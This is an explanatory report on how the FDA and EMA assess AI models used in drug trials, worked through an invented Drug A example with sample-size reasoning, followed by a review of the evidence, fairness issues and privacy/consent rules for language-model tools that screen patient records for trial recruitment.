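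The FDA contrasts this with Drug B, an injectable drug sold in vials. A model uses images to check whether every vial holds the right volume. The consequence of an error is high because a wrong volume can lead to a wrong dose. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

The reasoning about Drug B is hard to apply to patients. Measuring a sample of vials would reveal a camera that misreads the whole batch, though it could easily miss a single bad vial. If the sponsor of Drug A had a doctor review the model's decisions for one in ten participants, the other nine would have no more protection than before. Additional evidence usefully lowers the model's influence only if it bears on each participant.

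The FDA also asks sponsors to rate decision consequence without regard to how they use the model. An accurate model or a clinician's review of its output doesn't justify a low rating. Sponsors should consider how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how likely it is to occur.

The matrix comes from engineering. The FDA took the ideas behind the first three steps from V&V 40, a standard on verification and validation that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote for computer models of medical devices. Those models are based on physics. For example, an engineer might simulate how a stent bends with each heartbeat, check that the software solves the equations correctly and compare the result with a stent on a test bench. A model that learned from patient records isn't based on established equations, so most of the evidence for it has to come from its performance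 on cases it hasn't seen. The standard's way of rating risk works well for such models, but much less of its approach to evidence applies to them.

The idea had reached drug development before the draft appeared. In ACRO (2025), the Association of Clinical Research Organizations asked the FDA to cite a 2020 paper by Kuemmel and colleagues, which considered a credibility framework for models of how a drug moves through the body. The FDA has since returned to the idea for devices in a discussion paper that, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), weighs how independently a generative AI device acts against how consequential a wrong output would be. Independence is different from influence, since an agent that orders a repeat blood test acts on its own but may have little influence on whether a participant goes home.

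### Objections to the matrix

The American Society of Hematology (2025), which represents specialists in blood diseases, told the FDA that step 3 was not actionable. It said that the two terms were poorly defined and that the agency had not specified who determines the rating. It argued that anyone with an interest in the result could manipulate a subjective rating.

The FDA says that rating the risk takes judgement from both the sponsor and the agency, and it offers feedback on the rating. In practice, the sponsor proposes a rating and the FDA can disagree if it sees the proposal. This process is weakest when a sponsor rates a tool as low risk and never discusses it with the agency. A sponsor could also lower a tool's rating without reducing the risk much, by adding a check that changes few decisions.

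Another difficulty is deciding what is at risk. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's concern that the draft's scope suggests a broad idea of risk, but its examples are about harm to patients and not about damage to the information behind a regulatory decision. The EMA avoids this problem by treating patient risk and regulatory impact as separate triggers. A sponsor using the FDA's matrix could do something similar by writing down the worst result for participants and the worst result for the trial's conclusions, then basing the risk rating on the more serious of the two.

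ACRO asked whether sponsors should rate linked models, where one model's output feeds another, individually or as a chain. For a decision about a participant, the chain's rating matters because the chain can miss more people than either model does separately. Suppose a language model finds the relevant medical history in 95% of the people who will react, and a second model correctly flags 95% of the people whose history it receives. If the second model fails whenever the history is missing, the chain catches only about 90% of the people who will react (0.95 × 0.95).

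### Step 4: setting a target for Drug A

At step 4 the sponsor writes the credibility assessment plan. The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for high-risk models, but its Drug A example stops at step 3 because, it says, the right evidence depends on the details of each development programme. The rest of the example here is therefore invented for illustration, and none of its numbers are FDA standards.

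Suppose that 2% of participants have the reaction, and the sponsor decides that the model must miss fewer than 1% of these cases. A case is missed if a participant goes home because of the model's prediction and then has the reaction. At a miss rate of exactly 1%, one participant in 5,000 would react at home.

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the sponsor has to test the model on participants who did react. If the true miss rate were 1%, the model would catch all *n* of them with a probability of 0.99 to the power *n*. The sponsor wants a model that bad to have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, which requires *n* to be at least 299. Since only 2% of participants react, finding 299 who do takes about 15,000 participants.

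| Miss rate the sponsor wants to rule out | People who react, all of whom the model must catch | Participants needed if 2% react |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 14,950 |

If the test has one miss, the sponsor would need a much larger sample to rule out a miss rate of 1%, with 473 people who react, or about 23,650 participants in total.

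A rarer reaction doesn't make the test smaller either. If only 0.2% of participants reacted, the model could miss 10% of them and the rate of reactions at home would still be one in 5,000. Ruling out a 10% miss rate takes only 29 people who react, but finding them would take 14,500 participants. The size of the test depends mostly on how often the sponsor is willing to let someone react at home.

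Most drugs are tested on far fewer than 15,000 people before approval. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A has data from three earlier trials with 1,500 participants in total, 30 of whom reacted. It builds the model on two of the trials and tests it on the third, in which 12 of 600 participants reacted. The model catches all 12, but a model that misses 22% of such people would also do so about one time in 20. The sponsor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 22%.

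The plan also needs a target for how many people the model sends home. Otherwise, a model that assigned everyone to hospital would pass, because it would never send home anyone who needed to stay.

### What else goes into the plan

The riskier the model, the more detail the plan needs. The FDA may ask for very little about a low-risk model, but it may ask for everything on its list and more about a high-risk one. According to Al-Faruque's article, BIO, a biotechnology trade group, wanted the agency to state that models with little or no risk need no plan or report.

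The sponsor first describes the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and features, and explains why it chose this approach. If the sponsor started from a pre-trained model, it should also identify the pre-training data. A company that builds on a commercial language model may be unable to do so. According to Al-Faruque, BIO pointed out that sponsors often lack full access to their vendors' models. CHPA (2025), the trade association for over-the-counter medicines, asked the FDA what documentation would be enough when a company buys a model for a low-risk use.

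The plan then covers three sets of data. The model learns from training data. Developers use tuning data to choose among a few trained versions. Many computer scientists call tuning data "validation" data. The FDA avoids that word here, and in medicines development validation means showing with evidence that a tool does its intended job. Test data are for measuring the finished model's performance.

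The sponsor explains where the training and tuning data came from, how it processed, labelled and divided them, and what it used each part for. It should also explain why the data are relevant, meaning they include the key measurements and enough representative participants, and why they are reliable, meaning accurate, complete and traceable. ACRO objected that representativeness is often hard to demonstrate, and asked for advice on what to do in those cases. The Drug A sponsor would face this problem, because it has data on only 18 people who reacted, too few to represent every combination of age, kidney function and other medicines.

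The test data should be independent of the development data. The FDA suggests taking them from a different clinical trial or health care system, and asks the sponsor to explain and justify any overlap. For Drug A, holding back the whole third trial is a better test than setting aside random participants from all three trials. A random split would have put the same hospitals and laboratories in both the development and test data. The model could then have scored well by learning patterns specific to those hospitals, and its score would have been weaker evidence of how it would perform in a new trial.

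The sponsor should also describe how it established the correct answers in the test data (the reference method) and how well that method performs. For Drug A, two physicians might review each participant's hospital record and decide whether the reaction occurred. If they overlook one reaction in 20, the test can't support a claim that the model misses fewer than one in 100.

Every performance estimate should come with a confidence interval, and the sponsor should justify its choice of measures. If a clinician makes the final decision with the model's help, the FDA wants the two tested together (see the section on human oversight).

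Confidence intervals describe uncertainty about performance across a group, but the FDA also asks how the sponsor estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions. Suppose the model estimates a participant's risk at 1.5%, and participants below 2% can go home. If a second blood sample from the same morning would have raised the estimate to 2.5%, the decision depends on ordinary laboratory variation. Repeating measurements on the same people would show how often this happens.

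The plan should also set out the model's limitations, including possible bias. A model can perform worse for groups that are scarce in its training data, and this may not show in an overall score. If only two of the 12 people who reacted in the test were over 75, even a perfect result is almost no evidence of how well the model works for older participants. Finally, the sponsor describes how it checked the code for errors.

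### Steps 5 to 7: results, and what to do if they fall short

In step 5, the sponsor carries out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the FDA. In step 6, it writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any departures from the plan. For example, the sponsor may have had to exclude one hospital's participants because that hospital used a different blood test. The sponsor and the agency agree on whether the report goes into a submission or a meeting package, or stays on file for an inspection.

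At step 7 the sponsor decides whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA may reach its own view. The Drug A model is not adequate, because the evidence leaves open a miss rate of 22% and the target was 1%. The FDA lists five possible outcomes when the evidence falls short, which for Drug A could look like this:

- The sponsor adds other evidence to the decision, such as a second test or a clinician's assessment, and so lowers the model's influence.
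- It tests the model more rigorously or adds development data. More training data may improve the model, but only more test cases can narrow the 22%.
- It adds controls to reduce the risk, for example by having low-risk participants stay near the hospital and wear a monitor.
- It changes the modelling approach, perhaps to a simpler model that needs fewer examples.
- It rejects the context of use or revises it. The model could decide who gets extra checks while everyone still stays for 24 hours.

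Lowering the model's influence will often be the most practical choice. Suppose a blood marker measured four hours after dosing misses 10% of the people who will react, and the sponsor sends a participant home only if both the model and the marker indicate low risk. If the model misses 5% and its errors are independent of the marker's, together they miss 0.5%. Ruling out a 5% miss rate for the model takes 59 people who react, or about 3,000 participants in total, a fifth of the original number.

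This saving assumes that the model and the marker miss people independently. If both tend to miss people with mild early symptoms, the combined miss rate could be as high as 5%. To show directly that the combination misses fewer than 1%, the sponsor would again need 299 people who react. A second test therefore reduces the evidence the sponsor must collect only if there is already good evidence for that test and some reason to think it misses different people than the model does.

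A clinician's check likewise lowers the model's influence if the clinician examines the participant, has information the model lacks and is free to overrule it. A clinician who sees only the model's score adds very little. Either check may lower the rating from high to medium, but the decision consequence stays high, since a participant who reacts at home is in the same danger whoever made the decision.

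### What the EMA expects in late-stage trials

The EMA has no equivalent of the seven steps, but its reflection paper is more specific than the FDA's draft about how to test a model. This is particularly true for pivotal trials, the late-stage trials that approval mainly depends on.

The EMA counts a model that processes trial data as part of the statistical analysis. The sponsor of a late-stage trial should therefore describe the data processing and the model in the statistical analysis plan, and freeze both before locking the database and learning who received which treatment. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the EMA considers the results post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. For example, if a model measures heart function from scans, a team that already knew which group had received the drug could, even without meaning to, choose the version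 of the model that made the drug look best.

The EMA bars continuous learning in pivotal trials and requires sponsors to consult the regulator and amend the analysis plan if they want to modify the model. It also encourages sponsors to publish their models before using them in such a trial, so that outsiders can examine them.

If the model has high regulatory impact, for example because it affects the trial's main outcome, the EMA expects it to be tested on prospectively generated data, meaning data collected after development in a setting or population that represents the intended use. Old data can be misleading even when the sponsor has carefully separated test data from training data. The same patient may appear in two databases under different identifiers, or the developers may already know how earlier trials turned out. Testing on new data also shows whether the model works under current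 practice. The American Society of Hematology gives the example of hospitals that change their supplier of genetic tests, which can alter the format of the results and disrupt a model built on the old format.

The Drug A model doesn't analyse trial results, so the rules on statistical analysis may not apply to it. But it poses a high patient risk, and the EMA wants prospective tests for models in that category too. Testing it on data from a third trial that has already finished would probably not be enough. The sponsor could instead run the model in its next trial without acting on the predictions, while all participants stayed in hospital. If 20 of 1,000 participants reacted and the model identified them all, it would have identified 32 of 32 across both tests, and the upper limit on its miss rate would fall from 22% to about 9%.

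The EMA also says developers should use a test set only once. If the model fails and they revise it, they need a new, independent set. The FDA asks for independent test data but does not state this rule. Reuse can be very misleading when the test set is small. Suppose developers try 20 versions of the Drug A model on the same 12 people who reacted, and each version truly misses 20% of such people. If the versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one catches all 12 is about 76%. Real versions would share many of their errors, so the chance would be lower, but a perfect score would still be much weaker evidence than it appears.

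On measures of performance, the EMA prefers ones that a large imbalance between cases and non-cases doesn't distort. It suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four results: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The formula is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool no better than chance scores about 0. The invented search tool in the first section, which found 45 of 50 eligible patients among 1,000 records, has an accuracy of 90% and a coefficient of 0.50. With the same 50 patients among 10,000 records, its accuracy is still 90%, but the coefficient drops to 0.18 because there are many more false flags. The coefficient doesn't weight misses and false flags by the harm they do, so it can't replace a separate target for sensitivity in a safety tool.

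The regulators also differ somewhat on how far people need to understand a model. The EMA prefers transparent models, but may accept a "black box" if the developer shows that transparent ones perform unsatisfactorily. The FDA says that the complexity of AI models may call for transparency about methods. ACRO wanted the FDA to state that this means disclosing data, methods and how inputs relate to outputs, without requiring a model that people can interpret. For Drug A, the EMA's preference seems sensible, because only 18 people reacted, and a complex model trained on so few cases may well do no better than a simple formula that a doctor can check.

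### The ten joint principles

On January 14, 2026, the FDA and the EMA published ten common principles for AI across a drug's life cycle. The FDA (2026) says they are meant to inform, enhance and promote the use of AI to generate evidence. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) gives the full text in about two pages, with a sentence or two for most principles.

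Three of the ten principles are directly about risk and validation. Validation, risk mitigation and oversight should be proportionate to the context of use and the model risk. The context of use should be well defined. Performance assessments should cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, and use data and measures that suit the purpose. The other seven principles cover human-centric design, compliance with standards, multidisciplinary expertise, data governance, good development practice, life cycle management, and clear information for users and patients.

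The principles are useful mainly because the two regulators agree on them. A sponsor running a trial in Boston and Milan can prepare one description of the context of use and one risk assessment, and expect both agencies to recognise the approach. The principle on complete systems is broader than the FDA's draft, which asks for joint testing only when a person is part of the context of use. The FDA's draft also leaves out informed consent, but the principle on clear information extends to patients, so participants in the Drug A trial could expect to learn in plain language how well the model performed and that it would decide whether they went home.

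A sponsor could follow all ten principles in good faith and still have its plan rejected, because the principles leave the difficult choices open. They contain no method for determining model risk, don't define "proportionate", and don't cover how many cases a test needs or whether developers may reuse test data.

More detail may follow. The two agencies are working on a common vocabulary, and notes from a February meeting mention a glossary of AI terms in preparation (EMA, 2026). Later EMA notes describe a group that will coordinate AI guidance across trial regulation and clinical development, with a public consultation on a draft concept paper. In the US, Eglovitch (2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre plans guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

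### Should regulators set pass marks?

Neither the FDA nor the EMA sets numerical criteria for AI tools in trials, such as a minimum sensitivity, a maximum miss rate or a required number of test cases, so the sponsor has to propose them. The FDA asks for stricter criteria when the risk is higher, and the EMA says that a model's performance is more credible when thresholds are set in advance and related to the context of use.

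There are good reasons not to set the same numerical requirements for every tool. A sensitivity of 95% might be excellent for a record search, where a miss means one fewer recruit. For Drug A, it would mean that one in 20 people who have a reaction would have it at home. A useless tool that never flags anyone could also meet a pass mark for accuracy, as the American Society of Hematology illustrates with a rare leukaemia. If a minimum number of test cases were required, sponsors studying rare diseases might never find enough patients.

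The argument for numerical standards is that sponsors currently set their own and have an interest in choosing ones their models can meet. Two FDA review teams might also judge similar models differently, and an ethics committee without a statistician has nothing to compare a sponsor's figures with. According to Citeline's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development*, commenters on the draft asked for metrics, clearer guidelines and case studies. CHPA suggested a decision tree with examples of low-, medium- and high-risk uses, and ACRO wanted anonymised examples of models that had succeeded and failed in real submissions.

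A universal pass mark would probably do more harm than good, but regulators could standardise how sponsors set their own. A sponsor would state how often it would accept a participant being harmed because of the tool, convert that into a maximum miss rate, and set that maximum before testing. The model would pass only if the upper confidence limit on its miss rate, not just the observed rate, fell below the maximum. The sponsor of Drug A would then have seen at the planning stage that 12 people who reacted were too few for the model to pass.

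The FDA could also publish a few examples that continue through step 7. Its reason for stopping at step 3 is that the evidence depends on the details of each programme. That is a good argument against a general rule, but a weak one against examples, because they would not be binding. The FDA has already received more than 1,000 AI-related submissions, so it should have enough real cases to choose from.

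## Testing a recruitment tool

A hospital that wants to use AI for pre-screening will find little official advice on how to test it. The tool may fall outside the FDA's draft guidance, and where the guidance does apply, the risk rating will often be low because a coordinator checks every flag. The hospital and the sponsor therefore have to design most of the test themselves. Besides measuring how well the tool reads records, they need to check whether it brings more people into the trial and whether it misses one group of patients far more often than another, since an accurate tool can still fail in either way.

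### How a language model matches a record to a trial

The woman with heart failure may have a very long record. RECTIFIER is a screening tool that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built around a language model. Lab Manager reports that patients in its first study had an average of 120 notes each. Tools differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. A database query narrows the pool, for example to people with a diagnosis code for heart failure. Patients without the code never reach the model.
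2. Someone turns the protocol into separate questions, such as "Has the patient had a stroke in the past 90 days?" RECTIFIER used 13 prompts, which its developers refined on a small group of charts.
3. For each question, the software retrieves the passages most likely to contain the answer and gives them to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the software picks the wrong passages, the model never sees the stroke.
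4. The model labels each criterion "met", "not met" or "not enough information", and gives a reason.
5. The software combines the labels into a score, and a cut-off determines which patients the coordinator sees.

The cut-off score for flagging patients can matter as much as how well a tool reads their records. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted TrialGPT to search a San Antonio hospital's records for patients eligible for one trial. Their version flagged patients who scored at least 2. It missed two of the 11 eligible patients, both of whom scored about 1.7. A lower cut-off would have caught them, but the hospital would have to check it on new test data.

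### Where the matching goes wrong

Missing information causes many of the errors. If the woman's notes don't mention a stroke, she may never have had one, or another hospital may have treated it. *Smart Trial* (2025), which tested language models for recruitment through social media, found that they confused "no" with "unknown". *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) describes a related error, in which a model decides on a criterion before it has the necessary information.

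Developers have to choose how the tool treats criteria that a patient's record doesn't settle. Counting them as "not met" loses patients with sparse records, while counting them as "met" gives the coordinator more false flags. According to *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), when staff could typically obtain the missing information during screening, its absence lowers the confidence of TrialGPT 2.0, the successor to the original NIH tool, but doesn't automatically make the patient ineligible.

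Negation and nested conditions are another source of error. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that translates eligibility criteria into formal logic. In an audit of 348 criteria from 40 trials, VERDICT had translated 328 (94%) correctly. Eight of the 20 errors involved nesting or conditions and seven involved negation. In four others the system left out a condition, and in one it changed a condition's meaning.

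A misread criterion does more damage than a misread note, because the tool applies it to every patient. Suppose a protocol excludes people with kidney disease unless it is mild, and the tool drops the exception. It will then reject every patient in the hospital with mild kidney disease. A clinician can prevent this with fairly little work by checking the translated criteria before the search starts, since a trial usually has only a few dozen.

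Dates are difficult partly because doctors reuse text in their notes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* cites an analysis of outpatient notes in which 70% of the text came from templates or earlier notes. A note from last week may repeat "recent stroke" from a note written two years ago. The San Antonio tool scores each visit separately and does not yet track how events at different visits relate in time. Tools can also make mistakes with numbers. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) reports a numerical error that could have come from either extracting the wrong value or comparing the right values incorrectly. Testers should save the extracted values as well as the verdict, because the two faults need different fixes.

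Two doctors may disagree about what counts as "serious kidney disease", so a tool's answer may differ from the answer key without being wrong. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three language models with human reviewers on 341 pairs of patients and trials, and found that disagreement increased with the length of the criterion.

A model can also follow the wording too closely. TrialGPT 2.0 rejected one patient for a trial of first-line treatment because the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The patient's doctors knew that colleagues had at first mistaken the lung tumour for the spread of a different cancer, so the chemotherapy had targeted that cancer. They kept the trial as an option because the lung tumour was in effect untreated.

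### Accuracy on old records

*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the original TrialGPT, which attracted much of the early attention, on 183 synthetic patients. Its accuracy of 87.3% was close to that of the human experts, who scored between 88.7% and 90.0%. But the average patient description in the three test sets was only 89 to 156 words long, so the study shows little about how the tool would cope with 120 notes. Testing only on synthetic data was a common weakness, found in 16 of the 31 studies covered by *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025).

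RECTIFIER's first study, in 2024, used the real records of 1,894 patients. The tool had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for trained staff. It was only slightly better at finding eligible people, but it wrongly flagged far fewer ineligible people. It cost about 11 cents per patient.

In San Antonio, the adapted TrialGPT found nine of the 11 eligible patients among 149, while a coordinator who reviewed a shortlist containing all 11 found four. The tool's sensitivity was 82% (95% confidence interval 52% to 95%), so it could be mediocre or excellent. One of its three false flags was a patient with a recent worsening of heart disease, whom the protocol excluded for safety. Specificity gives every false flag the same weight, so a hospital should look separately at any criterion that protects patients.

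A recruitment tool can have a high negative predictive value and still miss many suitable patients. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Can Reliably Unlock EHR Data to Determine Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes a search of 1,476 records for a trial in a rare heart disease. Physicians checked 200 of the 1,446 patients the system rejected and agreed with 198 of the rejections, which the clinic reports as a negative predictive value of 99%. If 1% of all the rejections were wrong, the system missed about 14 suitable patients. It made 43 appropriate matches, so it may have found only about three-quarters of the suitable patients. Because the sample contained only two errors, the true share could be from about 45% to 96%.

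### From matches to people enrolled

The best evidence that a recruitment tool can increase enrolment comes from a study comparing RECTIFIER with manual screening. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to one of the two methods. In the AI group, staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients whom the tool flagged as eligible. Patient navigators then phoned the eligible people in both groups without knowing which method had identified them.

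| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was the time until staff established that a patient was eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, so staff established eligibility at nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of eligible people in each group, so manual screening must have failed to find many of them. Staff were almost as good as the tool at recognising eligible patients in the 2024 study, so the most likely explanation is that they ran out of time. The extra candidates found with the tool were no less likely to join once a navigator called.

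The result is encouraging but not very precise. With only 54 enrolments, the true ratio between the groups could be anywhere from barely above 1 to about 3. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among those who enrolled, but 54 people are too few to rule out an important one. The study also took place in the hospital group that built the tool, and three of the researchers hold shares in a company called AIwithCare. The heart failure trial tested a programme for getting patients onto the best available therapy, and people might be less willing to join a trial of an experimental drug.

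A larger randomised trial of the Dana-Farber tool, which searches scan reports for cancer progression, found no benefit. In the trial, reported in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, the tool emailed the oncologist a list of trials matching the tumour's genetic profile when a patient seemed to need a new treatment. Among the 20,707 patients, 2.20% of the email group and 2.03% of the control group enrolled in a trial, a difference that chance could easily explain.

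*From matching to facilitation* relies largely on this result to argue that accuracy is no longer the main obstacle. One reason to doubt this is that the tool was not very accurate in live use. It caught only 52% of the scan reports that preceded a new treatment, and 65% of its positive predictions were wrong. However, enrolment was no higher with emails even among the patients the tool identified as ready for a trial (18.1%, compared with 18.5% without emails). This supports the commentary's view that much of the difficulty comes after the match.

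The two studies also differed in what happened after the match. In the heart failure study, navigators phoned the patients. At Dana-Farber, the information went to oncologists, who had to raise the trial themselves in a busy clinic. The commentary estimates that a consent discussion takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. A hospital should therefore test the tool together with the steps staff will take after it flags a patient.

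Most newer prospective studies have not followed patients through to enrolment. From February to July 2026, Fang and colleagues ran TrialGPT 2.0 alongside the usual search at a tumour board in Illinois, where specialists discuss difficult cancer cases. The board recommended at least one trial for 21 of 27 patients, and for 10 of these only the tool had found the trials. The study did not measure how many patients joined a trial. The board recommended 45 of the tool's 339 suggestions. Most of the others were trials that the patient was eligible for but the doctors did not consider a good choice.

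The Cleveland Clinic search found 30 patients ready to recruit, compared with 14 from routine screening, but these too are candidates rather than participants. The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* describes using the same system to find patients for a blood cancer trial. The system found 50 candidates, while routine methods enrolled four people in 12 months. Despite the headline, the article doesn't report how many of the 50 enrolled.

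The evidence for saving time is stronger. In another part of the TrialGPT 2.0 study, two clinicians judged 100 patients against nine trials each, using the tool for half of the patients. The tool cut the average decision time per patient from 130 seconds to 58, not counting the time spent reading the patient's history. With its help, clinicians rated one clearly unsuitable trial as a good match, compared with 14 without it, but the number of good matches they dismissed rose from two to four. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show why a test should count both kinds of error.

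Rosenthal (2025), in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, reports an even larger time saving, from 20 minutes to 43 seconds for cases that needed manual review. A reviewer who spends 43 seconds may be checking the model's explanation rather than the record. The section on human oversight discusses this problem and a randomised study of staff who reviewed cancer records with AI.

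### A search of 10,000 records

Suppose a hospital uses a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to search 10,000 patients' records for a trial, and 200 of the patients are eligible. The tool finds 180 of them and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 people, so the coordinator receives 670 flags, of which 27% are correct. At 20 minutes per chart, Syed and colleagues' figure for manual review, checking the flags would take about 223 hours. Reading all 10,000 charts would take more than 3,300 hours.

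Now suppose the eligible patients belong to two groups, which could differ in ethnicity, in language or simply in how complete their records are.

| | Eligible | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 160 | 152 | 8 | 95% |
| Second group | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The tool's overall sensitivity is 90%, but it is six times as likely to miss an eligible patient in the second group as one in the first. The second group makes up 20% of the eligible patients but less than 16% of those the tool finds.

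The hospital would have trouble discovering this. It can calculate how many flags are correct from the coordinator's work, but the 20 missed patients are scattered among 9,330 unflagged records. A random check of 200 of these, as in Cleveland, would find none of the missed patients about 65% of the time. Even if the hospital had identified all 40 eligible people in the second group, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in that group would be about 55% to 82%.

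A more efficient method is to check whether the tool would have flagged eligible patients who reached the trial by another route, such as a doctor's referral. These patients may be easier to find than most, so the result will probably overstate how well the tool finds eligible patients. The hospital could also sample more heavily from the unflagged records where misses are likely, such as sparse records and those scoring just below the cut-off, and then weight the results to represent all the unflagged records.

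### Fairness and representative enrolment

A wrongly excluded patient loses the chance to decide whether to join the trial. The patient may not have missed a beneficial treatment, since nobody yet knows whether the drug works, but losing that chance can matter a great deal to someone with few options left. It is also unfair if the risk of wrongful exclusion falls mainly on people whose records are poor because they have had less access to care.

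The effect on the trial's results depends on how the groups differ. If the drug works equally well in both, missing more of the second group doesn't bias the estimated benefit, but it reduces what the trial can show about that group. If a trial enrolls 1,000 people in the same proportions as the tool flags them, the second group would have about 156 participants instead of 200. If all of them receive the drug and it causes a reaction in 1% of that group, the chance of seeing at least one case falls from 87% to 79%. If the drug's effect differs between the groups, the overall estimate also shifts, as in the earlier example of patients with sparse records.

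A recruitment tool should be compared with the methods a hospital already uses, which may be worse. In Cleveland, the patients found by the AI system were more often Black, and had fewer links to heart failure specialists, than those found by routine screening. A tool that finds 70% of the second group would be an improvement if staff had been finding 40%. The hospital should still try to close the gap, perhaps by having a coordinator review the sparse records by hand.

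Regulators ask for representative trials. E6(R3) says that participants should represent the people the drug is meant to benefit, although some early trials may not need such a varied population. In the EU, the Clinical Trials Regulation requires authorities to consider whether participants represent the population to be treated. The protocol must justify the balance of sexes and ages, but the regulation sets no similar requirement for ethnicity. The EMA's AI paper also says, in general terms, that developers should look for bias in their data and models.

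In the US, sponsors have to break down enrolment and results by sex, age and race when they report to the FDA. In 2022, Congress also required diversity action plans for most late-stage trials. A plan would state the sponsor's enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, and how the sponsor intends to meet them. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order.

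The FDA missed the June 2025 legal deadline for final guidance. The requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes the final version. Until it is published, the draft is at most a useful template. A sponsor planning a trial should check the guidance's status, since it could change before enrolment starts.

All these rules concern who joins a trial. A sponsor could meet an enrolment goal for the second group by recruiting at more sites and never learn that its tool misses 30% of eligible people in that group.

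### Privacy and consent before the first contact

In the US, a hospital can usually search records lawfully before asking patients for consent. The FDA generally treats a review of records to find candidates as preparation for a study, so its consent rules don't yet apply. They apply once a site carries out a test solely to check whether someone is eligible. The Common Rule, which covers federally funded research, lets an ethics committee approve a search of records for recruitment without consent.

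Under the main privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital normally needs a patient's written authorisation to use identifiable records for research. Researchers may search records without authorisation to prepare for research if the review is necessary and they remove no identifiable data from the hospital. An ethics committee or privacy board can also waive authorisation if the risk to privacy is minimal and the research would not be practicable without the waiver.

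These conditions affect the choice of tool. Syed and colleagues replaced TrialGPT's external model with a smaller one on their own servers because HIPAA restrictions kept them from using the original. The Cleveland Clinic system also ran behind the hospital's firewall. TrialGPT 2.0 runs in a cloud service designed to comply with HIPAA, and its web version doesn't need identifiable data and keeps users' entries for at most 24 hours. A hospital that sends identifiable notes to a vendor will generally need a contract that binds the vendor to HIPAA's rules, and should ask its ethics committee whether the search also needs a waiver. A coordinator who pastes notes into a public chatbot is unlikely to meet either set of conditions.

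In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for the search and an additional ground for using health data. National law determines much of the detail, so one country may require consent for a search that another allows without it. A large search of health records usually needs a data protection impact assessment, in which the hospital identifies the risks to patients and explains how it will limit them.

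Whether the hospital must tell patients also depends on where it is. HIPAA requires a general privacy notice that covers research uses, but no message to each person whose record a tool has searched. The GDPR is stricter and requires a hospital that collected data from patients for their care to inform them before using the data for a new purpose. A general notice may be enough if it is specific about recruitment, but a vague reference to "research" might not be.

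The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the 10,000-record example, a coordinator checks only the 670 flagged patients, so software alone rejects the other 9,330. It is unclear whether missing an invitation to a trial is significant enough for the restriction to apply. The argument for applying it is stronger when a patient has no other good treatment.

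Ethics committees become more involved once the site contacts patients. They review recruitment material, and the FDA regards advertising to potential participants as the start of the consent process. In the EU, the trial application must describe how the sponsor will enroll participants and identify the first act of recruitment. The committee will want to know who makes the first contact, because a call from a stranger who knows a patient's diagnosis can alarm them, and a call from their own clinic is usually better.

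If a language model writes to each patient individually, the committee has no fixed text to approve. It could insist on a template, or approve limits on what the model may say and ask to see a sample of messages. A chatbot that answers patients' questions is even harder to review, because it might understate a risk. The EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but this doesn't make its answers accurate.

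Testing a tool can itself be research that needs approval. The ethics committee at Dana-Farber reviewed the email study and waived consent because the risk to patients was minimal and the group was very large. That reasoning might not apply to a study in which software contacts patients directly.

### What no regulator has specified

Recruitment tools, like other AI tools in trials, have no official pass mark. No regulator has said how large a gap between groups is acceptable, how many unflagged records a hospital should check, or whether a sponsor should report the results. The privacy rules don't clearly require a hospital to tell patients that AI is searching their records.

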